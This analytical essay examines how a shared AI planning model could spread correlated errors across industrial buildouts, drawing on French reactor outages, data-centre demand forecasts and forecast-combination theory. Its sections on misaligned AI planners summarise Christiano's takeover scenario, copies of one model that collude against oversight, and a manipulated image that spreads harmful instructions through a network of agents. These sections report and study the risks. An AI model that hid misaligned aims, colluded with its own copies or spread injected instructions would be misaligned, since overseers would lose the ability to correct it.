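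EDF stopped the two reactors of the same series at Chooz within weeks. In August 2022, 32 of France's 56 reactors were offline, some for corrosion checks and others for routine maintenance, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. France, which normally exports power, had to import it during a European energy crisis. EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022* gives nuclear output for the year as 279 TWh, 81.7 TWh (23 percent) less than in 2021. In September EDF estimated that the decline would cut its 2022 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by about 29 billion euros, according to Energia.gr's *French EDF faces 29b hit to profits resulting from nuclear output decline*.

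Corrosion caused only part of this. ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, wrote that the outages were partly foreseeable, because EDF was already overhauling the fleet and had postponed maintenance during the pandemic. In October, strikes delayed work at nine reactors. S&P Global (2022) reported that delays to corrosion repairs at four reactors would reduce output by over 10 TWh, which is only part of the year's lost output.

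The cracks mainly affected the two newest series, the four N4 reactors and the twelve known as P'4. These made up 29 percent of the fleet's reactors and about 35 percent of its capacity. The 32 older and smaller reactors have different pipework and were much less affected, so having more than one design gave France some protection.

A hidden flaw can be more disruptive once somebody finds it. Merchant ships with suspect welds kept sailing because the war made the risk acceptable, but the French pipes feed cooling systems that a reactor needs in an accident, and neither EDF nor ASN could accept doubt about them. ASN refused to let Cattenom 1 restart before EDF had repaired welds with cracks about 5 to 6 millimetres in size. The discovery of the cracks was the common cause that stopped reactors across France in the same year, without any pipe having to break.

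EDF examined more than 112 pipe samples, developed a new ultrasound inspection, and decided to replace the pipes at all twelve P'4 reactors by the end of 2023, whether or not they had cracks. Standardization made this work easier to schedule, because one repair method and one set of parts could serve the whole series. But every reactor needed the same parts and skills at the same time, so EDF had to order tubes and elbows from several European steelmakers and arrange special training for dozens of welders, according to its *Update nuclear on May 18th 2022* (2022). The common fix still took about two years. Euronews (2022) reported that EDF also expected inspections to extend half of the maintenance outages planned for its older 900-megawatt reactors in 2023 and 2024 by about a month.

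### Power for data centres

Electricity planners are again facing a forecast of rapid growth, this time driven largely by AI. On PJM's grid, the largest in the United States, peak demand fell from nearly 170 gigawatts in 2008 to 153 in 2024. PJM now expects at least two decades of growth from data centres, electric vehicles and electric heating. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Backing Into the Worst Possible Power System* (2025) estimates that meeting this forecast with only coal or gas plants would take at least 70 of them.

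As in the 1970s, local utilities forecast demand in their own areas, and grid operators and NERC combine the results. Companies that build power stations, make turbines or lay gas pipelines can then plan from the same totals. The local forecasts depend on many of the same assumptions, such as how much computing AI companies will buy and how much power each chip will use. If AI companies buy less computing than expected, forecasts will be too high in every region with many planned data centres, and these errors will not cancel when the forecasts are combined.

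Duplicate requests can also push forecasts up. A developer who wants one data centre may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever power is available first. Suppose ten developers each need one gigawatt and each apply to four utilities. The utilities receive requests for 40 gigawatts, although the real need is 10. If each utility assumes that only half of its requests are serious, their forecasts still add up to 20. A grid operator can look for duplicates among its own members, but it may not see requests made in other regions. Developers have the same incentive as the builders who over-order transformers in a shortage, and it becomes stronger as connections become harder to get. A forecaster who extends the trend in requests would then count duplicates as demand.

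The early evidence on accuracy is mixed. NERC's *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) projected total peak demand more than 11 gigawatts above the previous summer's projection, compared with a 10-gigawatt rise the year before. But several areas lowered their forecasts because large customers were arriving more slowly than expected, according to Power Magazine. Over the same year, the grid gained just over 58 gigawatts of new resources, which outpaced demand growth and raised reserves across much of the continent.

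A single summer's figures cannot show whether a project is late or was never real. *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, 2026) also explains that NERC's summer assessments are meant for operators who have to meet demand in the coming months. They therefore do not test the long-range forecasts used to decide which plants get built. Those forecasts will take years to check.

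Past errors are only a rough guide. Before the AI boom, the Rocky Mountain Institute found that utilities' forecasts ran too high by about 1 percent for each year ahead, or 10 percent over a decade, according to Utility Dive. But in the late 1980s, utilities still cautious after their earlier losses forecast too little. The fibre boom suggests a more useful check: comparing the total with something that developers' requests cannot inflate. Odlyzko used the speed of home modems. For data centres, the comparison could be with the number of chips the world's factories can make in the years in question, and the electricity those chips would use if all of them were running.

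## The argument that one planner endangers a whole buildout

The fibre boom and the French reactors suggest that a shared error can be expensive. The argument that one AI planner could endanger a whole buildout goes further, and has four premises:

1. Firms will converge on one planning model, or on a few that are much alike.
2. The model's serious errors will be common to many users.
3. Nobody will catch these errors before firms have built a great deal.
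4. The losses will exceed the gains from better coordination.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who thinks each is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion only a 24 percent chance of being true. Even that chance could justify costly precautions if the loss might be permanent.

### How far firms will converge

No public figures show which models industrial firms plan with, so payments for general AI models are the nearest guide. The finance software company Ramp tracks these payments by American businesses on its platform. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that 43.8 percent of those businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8 percent paid OpenAI in August 2026. Its earlier *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that only 4 percent paid xAI in July.

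The investment firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found that 78 percent of the companies used OpenAI's models in production, according to The Decoder. The executives expected 53 percent of their spending on models in 2026 to go to OpenAI, and 18 percent each to Anthropic and Google. A market divided this way would be about as concentrated as one with three equal providers, even if many small providers shared the rest.

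Two firms that pay the same provider may still use different models. Some businesses on Ramp's platform now steer their staff towards cheaper ones, and the most advanced models' share of use fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent. Firms evidently don't always buy the most accurate model for everyday work, but a steelmaker planning a new mill would probably care less about the price per query.

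Many firms also pay more than one provider. Most large customers of the login software company Okta used several AI platforms in June 2026. Earlier that year, 16 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year before. Kharazian suggests in *Anthropic's breakout month* that different teams may prefer different models, or that firms are trying a second provider before they settle on one. But if a steelmaker's engineers write code with one model and its planners forecast demand with another, the company still has only one demand forecast.

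Weather forecasting shows more clearly how accuracy attracts users to a model. Up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's hurricane model predicted storm tracks better than any other public model, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced that the company had made its cyclone model open source in August, so any forecaster can run a copy.

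Yet the official forecasters still make their own forecasts rather than simply adopting its predictions. They adjust these forecasts gradually, because evacuations depend on them and a model can swing back and forth every six or twelve hours. The best forecasts of storm strength in 2026 came from a program that combines the leading models and corrects their biases as it goes. Forecasters can combine models this way because each storm tests all of them within days. Firms planning steel mills have no such record of tests. Since this gives them less basis for combining models, they have more reason to follow the one with the best reputation.

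Rivalry and secrecy make it less likely that an industry will rely on a single planner. A steelmaker may not want its order book in a system that also advises its competitors, and a government may refuse to let a foreign model plan its power grid. Open-weight models make it easier for firms to train a model on their own data and keep control of that data (Fortune, 2026). In November 2025, such models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But by Ramp's count, at most 6.4 percent of the businesses that pay for AI use open-weight models. Firms that adapt the same open model may also inherit the same flaws.

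Rivalry between countries could also encourage convergence within each one. The AI safety writer Wei Dai suggested this in a comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI could end in catastrophe. AI systems can coordinate more easily than people, so an economy run by AI would gain more from scale. Some countries might forbid AI-managed companies to merge, but others might let one AI control their whole economy to get ahead of rivals.

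The world is therefore more likely to rely on a handful of models than on a single planner. Having several models offers less protection than it might seem, because leading models from different companies made strongly correlated errors in the tests described earlier.

### Errors that reach every user

Private data would correct some shared errors, but probably not the most dangerous ones. A steelmaker can learn from its order book that a model is wrong about its customers, but not whether a new type of pump will last ten years or how much electricity data centres will use in 2035. If the model is wrong about general questions like these, the error affects every firm that relies on its answers and can reach every stage of the buildout.

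A model that does well on one task can also attract users who then share its errors on another. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's. But Local 10 reports that it underestimated storm strength so badly that a forecast based on past averages would have been more accurate. Anyone on any coast who relied on it for storm strength would have tended to expect too weak a storm.

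Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI agents to become more prone to failing in the same ways. Only well-funded developers can build the leading models, so many agents will probably run on a few similar ones. The models' training data already overlap, and developers may make the models more alike by training them on one another's output. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that newcomers such as DeepSeek have recently built leading models more cheaply, which could slow this trend.

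An attacker could exploit the planners' similarity. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps required grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubled every round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds. Planning agents that automatically exchange orders and schedules would have similar channels.

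The managers who approve plans may reject an odd recommendation, but an error that looks reasonable to one manager will probably look reasonable to the others.

### Catching the error in time

A shared planner has advantages in finding and fixing mistakes. If it receives data from every building site, it can respond to the first factory that uses more copper than planned by correcting the figure for all the others the same day. The European weather centre's developers did something similar in August 2026, when they released a simple correction for the model's estimates of storm strength. In tests on the 2025 season, it cut the error to a third. But errors in a long-range forecast of steel demand take far longer to show up than errors in a hurricane forecast.

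Simulation could supply some of the missing experience, since a planner can simulate thousands of buildouts before construction starts. Hammond and colleagues explain that such simulations have to be realistic enough to predict events and simple enough to analyse. They also reflect their builder's assumptions. If the planner wrongly assumes that pump seals last ten years, the seals will last ten years in every simulated factory. Only a physical test, or a simulation that someone else built from different data, could reveal the mistake.

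Fixing every copy of the planner at once is also risky, because a faulty correction spreads as fast as a good one. Suppose the planner has overestimated copper demand by 10 percent. If every copy is corrected at once and every firm cancels orders in the same week, mines that the buildout will need a year later may close.

Extra checks help less if the checkers resemble the planner. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about the layered protections that AI developers increasingly rely on. If three independent checkers each miss 10 percent of serious planning errors, one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If a tenth of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about one error in 93 gets through.

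Errors that appear in the first factory should be easier to catch under a shared planner than under many separate ones. The argument is much more convincing for flaws that take longer to appear than the industry takes to double its capacity, because most of that capacity may then have the flaw before anyone sees a symptom.

### Two reviewers or one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways for organisations to choose projects, given that everyone makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, any reviewer can approve it alone, much as one steelmaker can build a furnace that another has rejected.

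Suppose a reviewer approves a good project 80 percent of the time and a bad one 30 percent of the time. If each of two independent reviewers approves a project with probability p, the project is approved with probability p² in a hierarchy, where both must approve, and 1 − (1 − p)² in a polyarchy, where one approval is enough.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
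| One reviewer | 80% | 30% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 9% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 51% |
| Two copies that always agree | 80% | 30% |

A hierarchy, where both reviewers must approve a project, blocks more bad projects, while a polyarchy, where either reviewer can approve it, misses fewer good ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the polyarchy does better when a good project gains more than 1.3 times what a bad one loses. But if the two reviewers are copies of one model that always agree, the second adds nothing in either arrangement. An industry with a shared planner could therefore have many boards and approval steps but effectively only one reviewer.

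### Higher peaks and deeper troughs

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, asked what happens when few people hold most of a society's authority. He compared them to investment managers of varying ability who each manage an equal share of a country's wealth. If the managers are drawn at random from the same pool and scale brings no advantage, having fewer of them leaves the average result unchanged but makes results more volatile, because each manager's good or bad judgement affects a larger share of the wealth.

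Relying on one planner can make a very large loss more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose each planner has a 5 percent chance of making an error that destroys 40 percent of the capacity it directs. The average loss is 2 percent of total capacity whether one planner directs everything or ten independent planners each direct a tenth. But the chance of losing at least a fifth of all capacity is 1 in 20 with one planner and about 1 in 16,000 with ten.

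Volatility matters most if recovery becomes much harder below some threshold. Sah gives the example of a country whose credit rating collapses, so that it cannot afford to finish its projects for years. In a buildout, the threshold might be the electricity needed to run the factories that make new power equipment.

Evidence from national economies fits Sah's prediction. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth varied more in more centralized societies, both between and within countries, and that the best and worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025) concludes that democracies don't generally grow faster than autocracies but tend to grow more steadily.

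However, Sah's explanation may be wrong. Economic growth varies far more within leaders' terms than between leaders, especially under autocracy, so differences in leaders' ability cannot explain most of the pattern. Democracies may instead cope better with external shocks. Governments also differ from forecasting software in so many ways that these findings are only weak evidence about AI planners.

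Choosing the single planner with great care may not remove the danger. Sah argues that careful selection can fail in centralized societies because candidates learn to pass whatever test selects them, and the tests change more slowly than the abilities society needs. AI vendors could similarly tune their models to a planning benchmark that no longer resembles the industry.

A mistake in choosing one planner can also affect the choice of the next. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralized. A good manager in a centralized organization tends to appoint good successors throughout it, and a bad manager does more damage than in a decentralized one. A planner that helped train and test its own replacement would have the same kind of influence.

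### How large the coordination gain is

The gains from better coordination could outweigh the losses from quite frequent disasters, if industry recovers from them. In the earlier example of ten stages with four producers each, a shared forecast reduced the average shortfall from 7.7 to 4 percent. Suppose the shared planner also makes occasional errors that eliminate a full year's output, while independent planners never do. Industry still produces more on average with the shared planner as long as these errors happen less often than about once in 26 years. If three years' output is lost each time, the threshold is about once in 78 years.

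These limits favor the shared planner, because firms that can see their customers' orders already coordinate better than the example assumes. But they show that the argument requires errors that are frequent, take many years to repair, or leave the industry unable to recover, not just an occasional bad year.

Sah points out that too much coordination also does harm, because people communicate imperfectly and take time to do it, and that delays do more damage when conditions change quickly. AI agents communicate faster, but they can also lose information. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 articles in different styles and answer the same ten factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and planners could exchange exact figures instead of rewritten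 text, so this loss should be largely avoidable.

### What a central planner cannot know

Friedrich Hayek made a different objection to central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold. Statistics omit these details because they lump together things that differ in location and quality, so many decisions have to be left to the "man on the spot". That person can learn from prices what matters about the rest of the economy. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of users economise without needing to know why.

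An AI planner could answer part of this objection by reading data from every machine and ship as conditions change. It would still miss information that nobody records or that managers hide to get a larger share of steel or power.

Hayek's objection also applies mainly to a single plan for all firms. If each firm consults its own copy of a model, the copy can use that firm's local knowledge, and firms still trade at market prices. A firm that doubts the shared forecast can profit by opening a copper mine that its rivals thought unnecessary. Hayek wrote that goods keep flowing because of "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", but B can do so only if it has not made the same mistake as A.

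### A planner with several hypotheses

A capable planner might introduce variety itself. It could assign some plants to try less favored designs, and it could keep several forecasts of steel demand and shift resources as results came in.

However, the planner could test only the possibilities it had thought of. Forecasters run the European AI weather model many times with small variations to get a range of possible storms. Local 10 warned that these sets of forecasts would still underestimate the strength of storms in 2026, because the developers had corrected only the single main forecast. The range reflected uncertainty about the weather, but every run had the same flaw. Similarly, if a planner misunderstands how seals wear out, it could choose four different pumps for a trial, and all four could fail after eighteen months.

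Internal experiments work well for resolving known uncertainties, such as which of two furnace designs uses less power, but they help much less with an assumption that the planner never questions.

### Aims shared by every copy

A planner makes an honest error when it pursues the goals its users intended but makes a mistake. A misaligned planner pursues other goals because its training did not instil the intended ones. Honest errors may fall in either direction, and good evidence should correct them. A misaligned planner's harmful choices would tend to serve its own aims, and a capable one might hide them. If those aims came from training, every copy would probably have them.

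Copies of the same model do appear to share some tendencies. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of agents, each group running on one model, played a game where they had an incentive not to cooperate. Successful strategies were passed to later generations. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time, GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents often stayed below 60 percent. If a whole industry adopts one model, its planners may all share that model's tendencies.

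In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how such failures could become catastrophic. In the first part of his scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported profits, at the expense of what people want. As the economy grows too complex for people to understand, they lose the ability to correct its course.

In the second part, training also produces systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training because good performance is a way to gain influence, so developers might not notice anything wrong. At first it would make itself useful. But society might come to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. The systems might then gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued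 cooperation.

Christiano thought the trigger would probably be a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would respond badly to a local shock and make it worse. Conditions would then differ from those in which other systems were trained, so those systems would begin to fail too. In the discussion below the essay, however, he wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

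The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup at the same time, but that this is unlikely unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without especially strong coordination. Ngo thought it would be hard for AI systems to act together against opposition if each had only as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. A later commenter complained that the scenario was too vague about what the systems would do and why people could not recover.

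A shared planner weakens Ngo's objection. Copies of one model may have the same aims and could predict each other's choices well, so they would need less communication to act together. Copies that all want the same outcome for the world have reason to cooperate. But if each copy wants only to maximise the recorded profits of its own firm, the copies are rivals despite their identical training.

Copies with similar aims would also be poor guards against one another. Hammond and colleagues warn that many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one system to oversee another and fail if the two collude. They cite Eric Drexler's argument that developers can easily prevent collusion by giving the systems different training data and goals and limiting their communication. They also note that researchers had done very little to test whether such schemes resist collusion.

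When the danger is misaligned aims, using several planners is not clearly safer than using one. Suppose each of four planners has an independent 10 percent chance of having dangerous aims. The chance that at least one does is 34 percent, but the chance that all four do is only 1 in 10,000. Four planners are therefore more dangerous than one if a single misaligned planner can do irreparable harm by itself, but much safer if the others can contain it. The researcher Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, imagined an intermediate outcome in which AI systems take over some countries while people keep control of others. If all four developers use the same training methods, the planners' chances of having dangerous aims are no longer independent, and using four instead of one makes less difference, for better or worse.

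## Ways to keep errors independent and what they cost

A firm that distrusts its planning model can buy a second one and combine their forecasts. Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, weighting each set according to its past errors, and found that the combined forecast could be more accurate than either original.

### What a second planner adds

Take two forecasts with no bias, whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

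w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂,

which is smallest when

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The table applies this to two models whose errors have standard deviations of 10 percent and 15 percent.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the second model | Error of the best mix | Error of an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 9.97% | 11.2% |
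| 0.67 | 0% | 10.0% | 11.5% |

At a correlation of 0.6, close to what tests of leading language models found, the second model improves the forecast by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. The gain disappears when the correlation ρ reaches σ₁/σ₂, here 0.67. Above that, the formula gives the second model a negative weight because it mostly exaggerates the first model's errors. The firm would then have to subtract part of the second model's forecast, and few managers would trust a plan made that way.

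*Combination of Forecasts* shows that, with the right weights, a mix of two forecasts is at least as accurate as the better one. But a firm has to estimate the weights from past errors. If it assumes the errors are independent when their correlation is really 0.6, it gives the second model a weight of 31 percent and gets an error of 10.4 percent, which is worse than using the first model alone. Even twenty past forecasts are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, since a true correlation of 0.6 could easily show up as anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Over that range, the recommended weight on the second model falls from 26 percent to minus 24 percent.

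This may explain why simple averages so often beat cleverer combinations, a finding that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work by Elliott showing that the gain from ideal weights is often smaller than the error in estimating them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes Bates and Granger's weights as performing poorly in practice. But simple averages work best when the forecasts are about equally accurate. In the example above, an equal mix is worse than the first model alone once the correlation exceeds 0.25. The best weights also change if a shortage costs more than a surplus, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research.

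### Different data and different methods

Buying from a second vendor therefore helps only if its errors differ, and the most direct way to make them differ is to train the models on different data. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) reports an experiment that gives a rough idea of the trade-off. The researchers used Swiss records to predict which unemployed people would stay out of work for at least a year, so that a support programme could give places to the quarter most at risk. For each type of model, they trained eleven versions, each on a random half of the training data.

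With logistic regression, a simple statistical method, all eleven versions selected the same people for 86 percent of the places. With decision trees, which follow the details of their data more closely, the figure was only 26 percent. Jain and his colleagues then allocated the disputed places by lottery, giving better odds to people whom more versions had selected. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed fell from 63.1 to 62.9 percent with logistic regression and from 62.9 to 61.5 percent with decision trees. These losses were small compared with choosing everyone at random, which would have lowered the share to about 44 percent.

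However, all the halves came from the same records. Two electricity models trained on different halves of the same decades of slow growth would still both underestimate a boom. To remove this shared error, a vendor needs data from another source, such as another country or a firm's own order books. Such data may be scarcer or less relevant, and the Swiss experiment doesn't show how much that would reduce accuracy.

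Using a different method can make errors more independent still. A physical simulation calculates how a pump wears from the properties of its materials, so it won't necessarily repeat a mistake that an AI model learned from past maintenance records. The simulation can be useful even if it is much less accurate than the model. Combining a model whose error is 10 percent with an independent simulation whose error is 20 percent gives an error of 8.9 percent. Adding a second AI model as accurate as the first would give the same result if the correlation between their errors were 0.6.

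The simulation loses this advantage if its engineers take wear rates from the database used to train the AI model. It is also little help in predicting demand, which follows no known physical law.

### People who forecast first

Human forecasters are a readily available source of different errors. In Spiro's comparison, their errors were much less alike than the language models' errors. But their forecasts stay independent of the model's only if they write them down before seeing its forecasts.

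Suppose an in-house forecaster has an error of 15 percent, the model has an error of 10 percent, and the two errors are independent. If she sees the model's forecast first and moves halfway towards it, her error falls to 9 percent. But the correlation between her errors and the model's rises from 0 to 0.55, and the usual gap between the two forecasts halves. If her manager uses that gap to judge how uncertain the forecasts are, he will be too confident in the plan.

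A firm loses nothing by combining the two forecasts afterwards, because it still has both originals and can weight them however it likes. Keeping good forecasters costs money, but once a firm employs one, writing the human forecast first adds almost no expense. It also leaves a record from which the firm can estimate the correlation between the two forecasts' errors.

### Drawing lots

Firms that share a model can also avoid identical choices by choosing partly at random. Jain and his co-authors propose this for jobs, medical treatment and other scarce goods, mainly on grounds of fairness. When several people have a claim to something only one can have, a lottery gives each of them a chance. It also stops one mistake from making every employer reject the same applicant.

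In a simulation, each organisation could accept a quarter of applicants. It gave half of its places to the strongest applicants and filled the other half by lottery from the next strongest. In one typical case, this lowered the expected quality of those chosen by 2 percent and the share of people rejected by every organisation by more than 20 percent. On the Swiss data, a similar lottery lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percent. The losses grew disproportionately when more of the places were filled by lottery.

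The loss of accuracy also depends on which places are allocated by lottery. With decision trees, drawing lots where the eleven versions disagreed reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Drawing lots for the same number of places among people near the cutoff reduced it by 4 points.

A lottery would reduce crowding at building sites, even though sites aren't owed fair treatment. In the earlier example of ten smelting firms and ten good sites, the firms built 0.8 smelters on average if they all investigated the top site and 8 if each investigated a different site. If each firm picks one of the ten at random, they will investigate 6.5 different sites and build 5.2 smelters on average. Rivals can do this without sharing any information.

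Randomizing a quantity is a bad idea. If ten firms share a forecast of steel demand with an error of 10 percent and each adds its own random error of 10 percent, every firm's plan gets worse and the industry's total error rises slightly, to 10.5 percent. The shared error remains in full. Lotteries help firms choose between options that look about equally good, but they add no information about demand.

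*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and others, 2023) addresses the broader problem of bottlenecks, where one set of algorithms controls access to many opportunities. It argues for a system in which no set of algorithms severely limits what people can go on to do. The paper is about individuals, but a company with a new type of pump could face a similar bottleneck if every factory planner used the same model to screen suppliers. A few buyers who judged pumps by other criteria would give the company a chance to sell.

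### Releasing changes in stages

Some errors will stay shared whatever firms do, so it is worth limiting how far one can spread before somebody notices. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its Falcon software, and Windows machines repeatedly crashed and restarted. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1 percent of all Windows devices, but the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that a system used by more than half of the UK's general practices went down. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

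CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. Its own staff received each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty file belonged to a separate stream of frequent updates called Rapid Response Content, so staying two versions behind did not protect customers from it.

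In its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to stage these updates too. Each would go first to a small group of machines, known as a canary deployment, and CrowdStrike would monitor how they performed before sending it to more. The company also promised customers more control over when and where to install updates, more testing, and better handling of faulty files so that a bad one would not crash the machine.

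A planning model also receives two kinds of update: new versions and changes to its assumptions. Its vendor may test a new version for months, then change the amount of copper the model assumes a factory contains overnight, for every user. Both kinds of update need to be released in stages. This causes delay, which matters more in security, where attackers exploit the wait, than in planning a steel mill.

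A crash shows up within minutes, but a bad forecast may take years to detect. If a vendor gives a new demand model to one firm in twenty for three months, it will catch absurd answers and software faults but learn almost nothing about whether the five-year forecast is right.

### Pilot plants and limits on one design

For a new design, the equivalent of a canary deployment is a pilot plant that runs for a trial period before anyone copies it. The output lost by waiting depends on what the industry builds in the meantime. If the industry doubles every year, plants built during an eighteen-month trial make up 65 percent of capacity when it ends, by the formula used earlier for the flawed share. If the new design would have made those plants 5 percent more productive, building the old design instead reduces output by about 3 percent. Building the new design at once and then finding a flaw that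 closes every such plant would reduce output by 65 percent. If both losses last equally long, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of such a flaw is above about 5 percent.

No practical trial would have caught the cracks in the French reactor pipes, which EDF found more than twenty years after the Civaux 1 reactor first supplied power. Limiting the share of capacity that uses one design reduces the risk of a large loss even when nobody finds the flaw in time. If four designs have equal shares and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a disabling flaw, the chance of losing at least half of all capacity is 1.4 percent, compared with 5 percent if all capacity uses one design.

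Such a limit can be expensive because builders get better at what they repeat. If the cost of a plant falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles, splitting production equally among four designs leaves each one two doublings behind where a single design would be. Each plant then costs about 23 percent more, unless builders can apply what they learn from one design to another. The limit also has to cover components. Four factory designs with the same cooling pump would meet a limit on designs but could still all stop together. The corn hybrids of 1970 similarly shared the part that made them vulnerable.

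### Contracts that firms can cancel, and reserves

A firm can also pay for the right to cancel an investment. Suppose a steel mill costs $100 million and will be worthless if demand does not appear. For an extra $5 million, the equipment makers will let the firm cancel after a year, when demand is clearer, for a further $20 million. The flexible contract is worth buying if the chance that demand does not appear is above about 6 percent.

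A shared planner makes such contracts harder to get. An equipment maker can let one steelmaker cancel cheaply because another will probably take the furnace. If every steelmaker ordered on the same forecast and it turns out to be wrong, they will all cancel in the same year and nobody will want the furnaces. The equipment maker then has to charge far more for the right to cancel, or may go bankrupt when its customers cancel.

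Reserves have a similar problem, and here the extra cost is easy to calculate. Suppose an industry wants to run short of capacity only about 2 percent of the time. If it relies on one shared forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 10 percent, it has to build about 20 percent more capacity than the forecast. If ten equal firms each use their own equally accurate forecast and the errors are independent, a reserve of about 6 percent is enough. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the firms need 16 percent. The industry could spend up to the cost of the extra capacity, the difference between 20 and 6 percent, on independence before a bigger reserve became cheaper. That may not be much for copper, which keeps for years in a warehouse, but spare power stations and chip plants cost much more.

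### Why firms won't pay for it themselves

If ten steelmakers of equal size all plan with the better model from the first example, each has an error of 10 percent, and so does the industry's total. If one firm switches to the second model, and the two models' errors are independent, the total's error falls to 9.1 percent, but the firm that switched has an error of 15 percent. If three firms switch, the total's error falls to 8.3 percent, the lowest possible with these two models. Most of the benefit goes to the builders and carmakers who buy steel, while the three firms plan worse than their rivals.

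A firm that plans differently from the rest of its industry earns back part of the benefit it creates. When the other firms have built too little, it can sell its extra steel at shortage prices. But it isn't paid for the benefit to construction crews who can return to work because of that steel. And in most years, when the common model is about right, the firm's managers have to explain to shareholders why they chose a worse one.

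*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines a similar conflict among banks. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over different assets, but if many banks spread their money in the same way, they become more likely to fail together.

In a simple example, two banks can invest in two assets whose losses are independent and normally distributed, and a bank fails if it loses more than two standard deviations of either asset's return. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each fails 2.3 percent of the time, and both fail about once in 1,900 periods. If each splits its money equally between the two assets, the banks hold the same portfolio and always fail together, 0.23 percent of the time, or about once in 430 periods. Splitting the money makes each bank about ten times less likely to fail, but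 it makes a double failure more than four times as likely.

*A plan for better banking* (Harvard Gazette, 2011) describes a dilemma for regulators, which is that making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous. An energy regulator could easily create the same problem by requiring every utility to use the forecasting model with the best record. Each utility's plan would improve, but their remaining errors would coincide. Somebody who bears the cost of an industry-wide shortage has better reason to pay for variety. For example, a government that buys a lot of transformers could reserve part of its orders for factories that use a second design.

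### Rules on common suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising suppliers that many firms share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It lets the three European supervisory authorities designate some of these companies' technology suppliers as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities chose the first group in November 2025. They collected the registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts, then assessed each supplier by how much the financial system depended on it, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it.

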